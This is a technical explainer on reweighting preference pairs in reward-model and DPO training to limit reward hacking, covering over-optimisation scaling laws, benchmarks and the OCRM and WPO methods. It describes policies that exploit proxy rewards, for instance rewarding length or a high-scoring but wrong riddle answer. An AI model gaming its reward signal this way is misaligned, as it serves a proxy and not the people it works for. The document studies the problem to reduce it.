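# Reweighting preference data with a reward model to limit reward hacking in language models

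## Reward models, over-optimisation and what a weight on a preference pair does

After a language model has learned to predict text, its developers usually train it again so that its answers suit the people who will use it. This second stage often starts from preference pairs. Each pair has a prompt and two responses, one labelled "chosen" because a person or another model judged it better, and the other labelled "rejected". Developers use many such pairs to fit a reward model, which takes in a prompt and a response and returns a single number. They then train the language model to write responses that get high numbers. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

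A reward model's score is only a proxy for what people want, and a language model trained against it for long enough tends to produce bad responses that score well. One family of remedies leaves the responses unchanged and adjusts how much each preference pair counts in training. Whether this has any effect depends on details that are easy to get wrong, most of which can be worked out with simple arithmetic.

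### From ranked pairs to a trained policy

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, an assumption from 1952 about how comparisons come out. Each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and the chance that one response beats another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_0 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_0)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

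A reward difference of 0 gives the first response a 50% chance of winning, a difference of 1 gives it about 73%, and a difference of 3 gives it about 95%. Adding the same constant to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities.

Fitting a reward model means choosing $r$ to make the recorded labels as likely as possible. The reward margin $m$ is the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one, and the loss on a pair is $-\log\sigma(m)$. This loss is 0.69 at a margin of zero, 0.05 at a margin of 3, and 3.05 at a margin of −3, where the model scores the rejected response well above the chosen one.

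The language model in training is called the policy, since it amounts to a probability distribution $\pi$ over responses. The usual objective rewards the policy for high scores and charges it for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the model from which training starts:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

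The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the average, over responses from the current policy, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each response is under that policy than under the reference model. Identical distributions have a divergence of zero. If the policy produces only one in every thousand of the reference model's responses, all equally boosted, the divergence is $\log 1000$, or 6.9 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The constant $\beta$ sets the penalty per nat. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the standard reason for the penalty, which is that it keeps the policy near the kind of response that the reward model was trained on.

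There is a shorter route, which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced under the name DPO. The penalised objective has an exact solution, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) goes through the steps. The best policy for a reward $r$ is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$. The awkward $Z(x)$ is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the margin, and what remains goes straight into the Bradley-Terry loss:

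$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right),$$

with $y_w$ the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one. No separate reward model remains. The policy carries an implicit reward, and the expression in the large brackets is its implicit margin. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has made the chosen response twenty times likelier and the rejected one half as likely, the implicit margin is $0.1\times\log 40$, about 0.37. That corresponds to a predicted win rate of 59%.

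### What happens when the policy is pushed too far

Reward hacking means raising a proxy reward in ways that do not improve, or that harm, what the proxy is meant to measure. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) traces it to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Over-optimisation is the stage of training when the proxy reward still rises but true quality stalls or falls.

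Measuring that stage with human judges is expensive, because every point on the curve needs a new batch of comparisons. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAI's InstructGPT project and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" reward model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. Gao and colleagues trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those pairs. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and recorded the gold score, which the policy had no access to.

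They applied the pressure in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the policy writes $n$ responses and the proxy picks its favourite; this moves the output away from the initial policy by $\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$ nats. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed two simple curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d).$$

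Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants that differ between the curves, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL penalty coefficient above. Both curves rise to a peak and then fall. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ form using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

Suppose $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$ in the best-of-$n$ curve. Its slope is $1 - 0.4d$, so the gold score peaks at $d = 2.5$, where it is $2.5 \times (1 - 0.5) = 1.25$. This corresponds to a divergence of 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 samples. More sampling lowers the score, and the whole gain is lost at $d = 5$, though reaching that point would take about 200 billion samples. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$.

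One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among ten samples the proxy picked "A sponge", to which it gave 0.23 and the gold model 0.48. Among a hundred it picked a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. (Single questions are erratic. Among 30,000 samples the winner was an answer about potholes, which the gold model liked better than the sponge.)

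The gold score declined less with larger proxies, and proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. The KL penalty did not change the gold score at a given divergence, so in this setup it worked like early stopping, although Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be sensitive to their training settings.

They also suggest what the two constants stand for. Part of the shortfall comes from noise. If the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise of the same variance, and both are normally distributed, then selecting for a higher proxy score raises the true reward by only half as much on average. Such noise slows the rise in true reward but cannot make it fall. They attribute the fall to distribution shift, the difference between the responses the reward model was trained on and those the policy now produces. For example, a proxy trained only on data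 in which longer answers were better will keep rewarding length even where it no longer helps.

Four years on, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. In their model each response has an independent, normally distributed quality with standard deviation $s$, there are $M$ comparisons, and the policy may move at most $K$ nats. No policy that anyone computes from those comparisons can then gain more than

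$$s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of all responses that suit a given prompt. With $p$ at its most generous value of 1, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons lifts the ceiling from 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations. Five hundred times the data buys a bit more than a third. Experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model matched the shape: for the smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score and a straight line in $M$ only 57%, though plain $\log M$ did almost as well.

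The upper bound applies to every policy computed from the comparisons, so it applies however they are weighted. Reweighting can bring a poor fit closer to the bound, but it cannot raise the bound. The bound comes from a simplified model that ignores how real reward models generalise from one response to similar ones, but weights add no new information in either case.

DPO is also prone to over-optimisation, even though it has no separate proxy to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC, which apply other loss functions to the same implicit margin. They tried seven values of $\beta$ for each method and used GPT-4 to judge the summaries. Win rates rose and then fell as the divergence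 grew, following the same curve that Gao and colleagues had fitted for reinforcement learning. With loose KL budgets, the best model often appeared after a quarter of one pass through the data. IPO was somewhat less prone to over-optimisation than the other two, and small models did worst.

In those runs, the implicit reward's accuracy in ranking pairs was almost unrelated to the quality of the policy, so a weighting scheme that improves ranking accuracy does not necessarily improve the policy. The implicit reward also tracked response length more closely in smaller models and under tighter KL budgets. Rafailov and colleagues suspect that a model with limited capacity relies on the simplest feature that predicts the labels.

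### The weighted loss

A pair weight is a number $w_i$ that multiplies the loss of pair $i$. For $N$ pairs with margins $m_i$, explicit or implicit, the weighted loss and its gradient are

$$\mathcal{L}_w = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N w_i\log\sigma(m_i), \qquad \nabla\mathcal{L}_w = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N w_i\,\sigma(-m_i)\,\nabla m_i.$$

Each training step widens the margins, and pair $i$ contributes to the step in proportion to $w_i\,\sigma(-m_i)$. The factor $\sigma(-m_i)$ is the probability that the model currently gives to the opposite label. So even in the ordinary loss, where every $w_i$ equals 1, a pair with a margin of −3 contributes twenty times as much as one with a margin of 3. This is useful when the model is wrong and the label is right. But if the label is wrong on a pair that the model would otherwise rank correctly, that pair will be among the strongest influences in its batch.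 Several weighting methods are designed to counteract this.

Doubling a pair's weight does not necessarily double its effect on the finished model. Suppose that 100 people compare responses A and B to one prompt, A wins 73 times, and the model can fit any gap $g$ between the two scores. Training settles where the gradients from the two sets of comparisons cancel, at $73\,\sigma(-g) = 27\,\sigma(g)$, which gives $g = \log(73/27)$, or about 1.0. Multiplying the weights of all 100 comparisons by ten, or by a tenth, changes both sides of the equation by the same factor, so $g$ stays the same, even if the larger weights make this prompt dominate the total loss.

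Halving the weight of only the 27 dissenting labels changes the balance to $\log(73/13.5)$, about 1.7. The model then predicts that A wins 84% of the time, although A won only 73 of the 100 labels.

Both results come from one formula. If people prefer A with probability $p$, and comparisons that A wins carry weight $w_A$ while those that B wins carry weight $w_B$, then the fitted gap is

$$g = \log\frac{p}{1-p} + \log\frac{w_A}{w_B}.$$

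The second term is zero if the weight does not depend on which response was preferred. Otherwise, the weight shifts the target, and adding more data will not correct the shift.

The next example is a reward model whose only input is which response is longer. Its one parameter, $\theta$, is the bonus it gives the longer response. The data hold 100 pairs, each on a different prompt, and the longer response won 60 of them. That share is within the range of 56% to 63% that *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites for open preference datasets. Unweighted training gives $\theta = \log(60/40)$, about 0.41. If the 60 pairs that the longer response won are given a weight of two thirds, they count as 40, the same as the other 40 pairs, and $\theta$ falls to zero. Giving all 100 pairs a weight of two thirds would leave $\theta$ at 0.41.

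This is the basic case for reweighting against a spurious feature, a property such as length that predicts the label in the data without making a response better. But some of the 60 longer responses presumably won because their extra sentences were useful, and the reduced weight applies to those pairs as well as to the ones won by padding. A richer reward model trained on the same weighted pairs would get a weaker signal about useful detail.

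The weights affect the length model because it has only one parameter to fit 100 pairs, so they determine which labels it fits best. If it had a separate free parameter for every pair, it could fit all 100 labels, and the weights would not affect which ones it fit. Real reward models lie somewhere between these extremes. When they cannot fit every label, the weights determine which errors they make, even when the weights do not depend on the labels.

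A shortage of data can also lead to reward hacking. When each region of the data holds only a few comparisons, the fit partly reflects chance features of the sample. Weighting changes how much each of these features matters, and can make the problem worse. If 10 pairs out of 100 carry a weight of 10 and the rest a weight of 1, the sample is about as informative as 33 equally weighted pairs, by the usual formula $(\sum w_i)^2/\sum w_i^2$. For this reason, Ackermann and colleagues, who weight pairs by how likely the current policy is to produce them, accept some bias in exchange for less extreme weights.

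Early stopping also matters, because the weight on a preference pair sets how quickly the model learns from it. Two runs with different weights can differ greatly halfway through training even if they would eventually reach the same result. For large networks, the effect of the weights depends mostly on stopping early.

### Why weights can fade in large networks

Byrd and Lipton reported in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018) that weights on training examples affected deep networks early in training, but that the effect gradually faded as long as the network could separate the training data. Adding L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, or batch normalisation restored some of the effect, but dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not.

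Once a network can get every label right, it can always lower the logistic loss by widening the margins further. When the margin $m$ on a pair is large, the loss is close to $e^{-m}$, so a weighted loss $w\,e^{-m}$ equals $e^{-(m-\log w)}$. A weight of 2 therefore has the same effect as subtracting $\log 2 \approx 0.7$ from the margin, which is a large change to a margin of 1 but a negligible one to a margin of 30. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, formalise this observation by analysing which solutions gradient descent tends to reach.

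Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, then extended the result to weights that change during training. (ERM, empirical risk minimisation, is plain unweighted training.) Their simplest proof uses a linear model with more parameters than examples and a squared loss. Every training step adds some combination of the training inputs to the parameters, so the parameters never leave the space that those inputs span. Exactly one point in that space fits all the labels, and training ends there whichever weights are used, though the weights affect the path it takes. On six images of handwritten digits, unweighted training, fixed weights and a method that keeps raising the weight of the worse-performing group all arrived at the same parameters. Zhai and colleagues prove a matching result for very wide neural networks. They also show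 that regularisation lets the weights affect the final model only if it is strong enough to noticeably worsen the fit to the training data.

Their theorem for changing weights requires each weight to converge to a positive value, so it does not cover schemes that delete pairs. It also does not cover schemes that flip or soften labels, because the network is then trained to fit different labels.

Later work has mostly studied the benefit of weights early in training. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on four digit classes, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Without weights, the network told the common classes apart by step 40, separated common from rare by step 150, and told the two rare classes apart only at step 183. With weights, it learned all three distinctions by about step 70. In the simplified model that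 they solve exactly, the time to learn a distinction is inversely proportional to its strength in the data, and distinctions among common classes are stronger than those among rare classes by roughly the square root of the imbalance, about 3.2 here. Weights even out these strengths, but the weighted and unweighted versions still reach the same solution.

A replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), found the same fading on separable data, but the weights kept their effect to the end of training on data that a simple model could not separate. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) deliberately works in the second setting. It studies networks in which only the last layer is retrained, with few enough parameters that the weights still matter.

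None of these experiments trained a reward model on preference pairs, so applying their results to reward models is partly inference. A large reward model could probably memorise its labels, because most pairs have only one label, with no second label to contradict it. But *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) reports that standard practice is a single pass through the data, to avoid overfitting. In a single pass, the model updates on each pair before it can memorise it, so weights can still affect what it learns. Eight of the eighteen best reward models trained for that paper went through the data twice, though, and whether the effect of reweighting lasts over additional passes would need to be checked.

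### Two benchmarks for reward models

Many papers on weighting methods report results on RM-Bench or RewardBench 2. Both benchmarks test whether a reward model gives the right response the higher score, but they make this difficult in different ways.

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether reward models respond to content or to style. It illustrates the difficulty with three statements about Schrödinger's cat, scored by a reward model with 8 billion parameters. The correct statement scored 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the statement false but lowered the score only to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the false statement raised its score to 4.66.

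The benchmark has 1,327 prompts in chat, code, mathematics and safety. For most of them, GPT-4o wrote both the correct and the incorrect response, so that a reward model cannot identify the correct response by a stronger model's style. Each response comes in three versions: short, long in plain text, and long with Markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. Pairing every version of the correct response with every version of the incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt, which Liu and colleagues sort into three splits.

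| Split | Style of the correct response | What tends to score well |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | longer or more formatted than the incorrect one | attention to content, or a liking for style |
| Normal | same as the incorrect one | attention to content |
| Hard | shorter or plainer than the incorrect one | attention to content, against the pull of style |

A reward model that measured only length would score very well on Easy, near chance on Normal and very badly on Hard. In October 2024 the model with the best average, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 89.0% on Easy, 74.7% on Normal and 46.6% on Hard, where chance is 50%. Reward models have improved since, and according to Wang, Donoway and Murfet, the most robust to length and formatting are those trained on 26 million curated pairs. A method that removes a length bias should lose points on Easy as it gains them on Hard, so the overall average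 may hardly move. A fall on Normal is more worrying, because style was no help there to begin with.

RewardBench 2 is broader, with 1,865 prompts that cover factual accuracy, precise instructions (such as answering without the letter u), mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and "ties". In every category except ties, the reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, so random guessing scores 25%. Ties are questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and the reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, without large gaps among the right ones. About 70% of the prompts come from real conversations with chatbots and had not appeared in earlier tests. Leading models scored at least 20 points lower than on the first RewardBench.

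These scores are useful for limiting reward hacking only if they predict the behaviour of a policy trained against the reward model. The evidence for RM-Bench is weak. Liu and colleagues compared four reward models with the policies trained on them and found a correlation of 0.55 with performance on downstream tasks, which could be chance ($p = 0.07$). Malik and colleagues found that, across 113 reward models, the RewardBench 2 score had a correlation of 0.87 with performance in best-of-16 sampling. But when they tested 17 reward models in reinforcement learning, the relation mostly disappeared. Reward models with scores from about 50 to 68 produced policies of similar quality, as long as the reward model and the policy descended from the same base model. When they did not, some of the highest-scoring reward models failed to improve the policy.

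## Weighting pairs by how likely the current policy is to produce them

A reward model learns from responses that the starting model wrote, but it then has to score responses from a policy that keeps changing. Collecting new comparisons on the policy's latest responses would remove the mismatch but require more human labelling. Keeping the old pairs and giving more weight to those that the current policy would be likely to write requires less. Ackermann and colleagues do this when they fit the reward model, and call the method off-policy corrected reward modelling (OCRM). "Off-policy" data come from a policy other than the current one. Other researchers have used similar weights in DPO.

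### Why unlimited data would not help

Suppose that extra detail improves a terse summary but worsens a full one, so a full summary beats a terse one in 73% of comparisons and an overlong summary beats a full one in only 27%. The reward model has a single parameter, $\theta$, which is the bonus it gives the longer summary. The starting model writes tersely, so 90% of its pairs compare a terse summary with a full one, and 10% compare a full summary with an overlong one. The longer summary then wins $0.9 \times 73\% + 0.1 \times 27\% = 68.4\%$ of all comparisons, and fitting the reward model gives $\theta = \log(68.4/31.6)$, or about 0.77. Collecting more pairs from the same model would only make this estimate more precise.

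Training against this reward model makes the policy write longer summaries. Once the proportions have reversed, so that 90% of the policy's pairs would compare a full summary with an overlong one, the best value of $\theta$ is −0.77. The old reward model still rewards length, which now makes the summaries worse.

The trouble comes from having one parameter for two situations. With a separate bonus for each and enough data, both estimates would be right however often each comparison came up. Ackermann and colleagues therefore assume that no setting of the reward model's parameters reproduces the true reward. Statisticians call such a model misspecified. Let $\theta^\circ$ be the parameters with the lowest expected loss on pairs from the starting policy $\pi_1$, and $\theta^*$ those with the lowest expected loss on pairs from the current policy $\pi_i$. By definition,

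$$\mathcal{L}^{\pi_i}(\theta^\circ) \ge \mathcal{L}^{\pi_i}(\theta^*).$$

Ordinary training converges to $\theta^\circ$ as the data grow, so the gap generally remains when the model is misspecified. The policy's updates use the reward model's scores, so the error affects them too, and training may not lead to the best policy even with unlimited data and training time.

It is hard to say how far this describes a real reward model. In most of the experiments below, a reward model with one or two billion parameters probably cannot perfectly imitate the eight-billion-parameter gold model it learns from. But it also learns from a limited number of pairs, and weighting the pairs cannot correct the errors this causes.

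### The weight as a ratio of probabilities

Importance weighting is a standard way to estimate an average over one distribution from samples of another. If the samples come from $P_0$ and the average should be over $P_1$, each sample's loss $\ell$ gets the factor $P_1/P_0$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{P_1}[\ell] = \sum_z P_1(z)\,\ell(z) = \sum_z P_0(z)\,\frac{P_1(z)}{P_0(z)}\,\ell(z) = \mathbb{E}_{P_0}\!\left[\frac{P_1}{P_0}\,\ell\right].$$

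The probability of a labelled pair has four factors: the chance of drawing the prompt, the chance that the policy writes each of the two responses, and the chance that people prefer the one they did. Only the middle two depend on the policy. The others cancel, which leaves

$$w(x,y_w,y_l) = \frac{\pi_i(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_i(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_1(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_1(y_l\mid x)}.$$

In the example, pairs with a terse summary get a weight of $0.1/0.9$, or one ninth, and pairs with an overlong summary get a weight of 9. The weighted proportions become 10% and 90%, and $\theta$ moves to −0.77 with no new comparisons. Because the weight doesn't depend on which response won, it changes which comparisons the model fits well but not the target for any comparison.

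For language models, these ratios quickly become very large or very small because the probability of a response is a product over its tokens (the words or word pieces that the model writes one at a time). If the current policy makes every token in a pair of 50-token responses 10% more likely than the starting model did, the pair's weight is $1.1^{100}$, or about 13,800. If it makes every token 10% less likely, the weight is $0.9^{100}$, or about 0.00003.

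Over pairs from the starting model, the weight averages exactly 1, but its logarithm averages $-2\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_1\,\|\,\pi_i)$, which becomes more negative as the policy moves away from that model. Most pairs therefore get weights near zero, and a few very large weights keep the average at 1. A reward model trained with these weights would depend almost entirely on a handful of pairs.

The error bound that Ackermann and colleagues prove makes the cost explicit. Suppose that no pair's loss exceeds $C$ and no weight exceeds $W$. Then the parameters $\tilde\theta$ fitted to $N$ weighted pairs satisfy, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

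$$\mathcal{L}^{\pi_i}(\tilde\theta) - \mathcal{L}^{\pi_i}(\theta^*) \;\le\; 4W\,\mathfrak{R}_N(\mathcal{F}) + W C\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}.$$

Here $\mathfrak{R}_N(\mathcal{F})$ is the Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well the reward model's margins could fit random labels on $N$ pairs. Both terms shrink to zero as $N$ grows, so the weighted fit converges to the right target. Both are proportional to the largest weight, $W$, so a $W$ ten times as large requires about a hundred times as many pairs for the same guarantee. With the 278,496 pairs in the main experiments and 95% confidence, the second term is about $0.005\,WC$. Once $W$ passes about 200, the bound exceeds the largest possible loss and guarantees nothing, and a single pair with the weight of 13,800 above puts $W$ far past that point.

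OCRM uses two common methods to reduce the variance of the weights. Flattening raises each weight to a power $\eta$ between 0 and 1, where 1 is the full correction and 0 gives every pair the same weight. Relative weighting replaces the denominator with a mixture of the old and new distributions, $\alpha P_0 + (1-\alpha)P_1$, so that no weight can exceed $1/(1-\alpha)$. Each method also introduces bias, because the weighted pairs no longer represent the current policy exactly. The convergence guarantee applies only to the full weights.

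### Training in rounds

The exact method would retrain the reward model after every policy update, which is too expensive. Ackermann and colleagues work in rounds instead. Their main experiments train the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO uses a second network, the value network, to predict the reward that the policy will earn, and it reinforces responses that beat the prediction. The first round is ordinary RLHF. Each later round has the following steps:

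1. Compute how likely the current policy and the starting model are to write the responses in each original pair, and set the pair's weight from the ratio.
2. Retrain the reward model on the same pairs with these weights.
3. Make the current policy the new reference for the KL penalty, because the new reward model should be most accurate near it.
4. Reset the value network and the optimiser's running averages, which belonged to the old reward.
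5. Train the policy on another 100,000 of its own responses.

Shorter rounds gave worse results, possibly because the value network predicts badly just after a reset, which distorts the updates.

A small demonstration follows the theory most closely. The responses are points in a square, the true reward has many peaks, and the reward model is a network with four hidden units, far too small to represent the true reward. With unflattened weights and retraining after every 200,000 samples, the policy came close to the best possible reward in three rounds. Under ordinary PPO, the true reward rose at first and then fell.

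The language model experiments used two tasks: TL;DR, which involves summarizing Reddit posts, and AlpacaFarm, a set of chatbot instructions, with long examples removed. A gold reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, labelled the training pairs and evaluated the results. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the gold model preferred the trained model's response to the reference response in the dataset.

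| Task and model | DPO | PPO | OCRM, two rounds | OCRM, three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, Pythia 1B | 43.7 | 62.9 | 71.4 | 73.6 |
| TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | 64.8 | 47.3 | 63.4 | 75.4 |
| TL;DR, Pythia 6.9B | 70.3 | 64.9 | 78.6 | 79.8 |
| TL;DR, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 76.1 | 80.5 | 87.7 | 89.6 |
| AlpacaFarm, Pythia 1B | 12.4 | 21.3 | 25.3 | 24.5 |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 67.6 | 66.1 | 68.5 | 69.5 |

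(The 6.9B runs replaced PPO with GRPO, which compares several responses to the same prompt and needs no value network.)

The three rounds together used 300,000 policy samples on TL;DR, the same number as plain PPO, so longer training does not explain the difference there. The first row averages three seeds, with standard deviations between 0.7 and 2.9 points, and the other rows are single runs. The gains on summaries are large for every model. On AlpacaFarm they are only three or four points, and for Pythia the third round was slightly worse than the second.

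Further runs with Pythia 1B on TL;DR suggest that the improvement does not depend on one judge or one setting. When GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold model as both labeller and judge, the win rate rose from 57.0% with PPO to 70.4% after three rounds. In one run, the gold win rate rose from 71.7% after three rounds to 74.4% after four and 74.9% after five. Three rounds took 653 minutes on eight GPUs, against 549 for PPO, a modest increase because most of the time goes into generating responses. Variety fell slightly, from 11.9 to 11.3 distinct meanings among 20 answers from the Qwen model to the same AlpacaFarm prompt.

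### How much the weights contribute

OCRM changes several things at once, and Ackermann and colleagues tested some of them separately on TL;DR with Pythia 1B, with one seed each.

| Training | Gold win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO, resetting the value network and optimiser | 60.0% |
| PPO, moving the KL reference | 67.5% |
| OCRM, two rounds | 68.6% |
| OCRM, three rounds | 71.7% |

The method in the third row keeps the first reward model throughout and uses no weights, yet it gains 7.9 points, about two thirds of the full method's 12.1-point gain. Two-round OCRM leads it by 1.1 points, less than the variation between seeds in the main experiment. After three rounds, the lead is 4.2 points.

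Moving the reference helped more in practice than reducing the penalty coefficient $\beta$, although the two are equivalent in theory if the reward stays the same. The best policy for a reward $r$ is proportional to $\pi_1\exp(r/\beta)$. If that policy becomes the reference and training starts again with the same reward, the new best policy is proportional to $\pi_1\exp(2r/\beta)$, just as if $\beta$ had been half as large from the beginning. Ackermann and colleagues tried a range of $\beta$ values for plain PPO, and although some improved its gold score, none reached that of OCRM.

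Some of the same researchers studied this effect on its own in a follow-up, *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch et al., 2026). They used GRPO with a single, unweighted reward model and moved the reference at regular intervals, a technique called reference resets. Resets raised the TL;DR win rate from 62.2% to 78.1% for Pythia 1B, from 68.5% to 76.4% for Pythia 2.8B, and from 54.1% to 70.2% for the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5. Lowering $\beta$ did not match these gains either.

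Their explanation involves the shape of the optimum. After each reset, the gradient grows sharply and the reward rises. If training continues after the reward levels off, the gradient shrinks again and the policy settles in a flatter region, where small changes to its parameters hardly affect the reward. At the same time, the reward model's loss on the policy's responses, measured with gold labels, falls. The reward model has not changed, so the policy must have moved to responses that the reward model scores more accurately. The mathematical argument linking flatness to accuracy assumes continuous actions and a smooth true reward, neither of which fits text well, so the support for this link comes mostly from the measurements.

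OCRM is instead meant to make the reward model more accurate on responses the policy already produces. It also includes reference resets, so an improvement in accuracy during OCRM could come from the reweighting or the resets. Resets are also no longer unusual. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) lists several training recipes that update the reference during training.

The best evidence that OCRM adds something beyond resets comes from the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on TL;DR. Resets alone made little difference (82.0%, compared with 82.5% without them), while OCRM raised the result from 80.5% to 89.6%. This comparison is suggestive at best, because the two experiments used different reinforcement learning algorithms and starting models, and only the resets experiment tuned the KL penalty for its baseline.

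Even if retraining the reward model does help, the weights may not be the reason, because they vary little even when the ratios differ enormously. All the language model experiments used $\eta = 0.001$ and $\alpha = 0.9$. If a pair has a log-ratio of 100, the current policy is $e^{100}$ times more likely than the starting model to produce it. Flattening alone turns this ratio into $e^{0.1}$, a weight of about 1.1. The relative weighting caps the ratio at 10 before the flattening, which lowers the weight to $10^{0.001}$, or about 1.002. A pair with a log-ratio of −100 still gets a weight of 0.90.

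Multiplying every pair's weight by the same factor doesn't change which reward model fits best, so only this narrow spread can have an effect. In the example with summaries, suppose the log-ratio were 100 higher for pairs with an overlong summary than for pairs with a terse one. Flattening alone would give the overlong-summary pairs 1.1 times the weight of the terse-summary pairs, and $\theta$ would go from 0.77 to 0.75, whereas the full correction takes it to −0.77.

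Ackermann and colleagues defend the choice of exponent by noting that with responses of 106 tokens it is roughly equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the per-token ratios. That would need an exponent of $1/106$, or 0.0094, and 0.001 is about nine times flatter still. They did try larger values in two-round runs on TL;DR, this time with the "deduped" version of Pythia 1B and without relative weighting:

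| Exponent $\eta$ | Gold win rate |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 74.3% |
| 0.003 | 70.0% |
| 0.01 | 74.3% |
| 0.03 | 72.2% |

Plain PPO scored 64.4%. If the weights caused the gain, a thirtyfold increase in the exponent should produce some pattern in the scores, but there is none. The experiments lack a run with an exponent of zero, which would retrain the reward model in each round but count every pair equally. Retraining by itself could well help, because two reward models trained on the same data in a different random order make partly different mistakes, and a policy that has learned to exploit the first model's mistakes would lose some of that advantage under the second. Without that run, the safest reading is that most of OCRM's gain comes from moving the reference, some may come from retraining, and the weights probably add little. The theory behind the full weights may still be right, since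 these experiments barely test it.

### WPO: the policy's own probability as the weight

*WPO* (weighted preference optimisation; Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea to DPO earlier. DPO normally trains on a fixed set of pairs, often written by other models, and weights them equally even if the current policy is unlikely to write anything similar. *WPO* multiplies each pair's DPO loss by $\pi(y_w\mid x)\,\pi(y_l\mid x)$. The paper motivates this weight by imagining a process that repeatedly draws a prompt, samples two responses from the current policy, and keeps the pair only if it is in the dataset and therefore has a label. In the long run, each pair would appear in proportion to that product, so weighting the loss has the same effect without the sampling. The weights change as the policy trains, but the gradient does not pass through them, so the policy cannot lower its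 loss by shrinking them.

The raw product is useless in practice. A response of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.8, has a total probability of about two in ten billion. WPO therefore takes the geometric mean over tokens, which is 0.8 in this case whatever the length:

$$w(x,y) = \exp\!\left(\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log\pi(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})\right).$$

Another problem is that a policy's next-token probabilities are more concentrated on some prompts than on others. If its most likely next token has a probability of 0.9 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, responses to the second prompt get lower weights even when the policy generated them. Zhou and colleagues correct for this by dividing each token's probability by $\sum_v \pi(v)^2$, the average probability of a token sampled from the policy. If the alternatives are a single token with 0.1 on the first prompt, and two with 0.3 and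 0.2 on the second, the divisors are 0.82 and 0.38. The most likely tokens then score 1.1 and 1.3 instead of 0.9 and 0.5.

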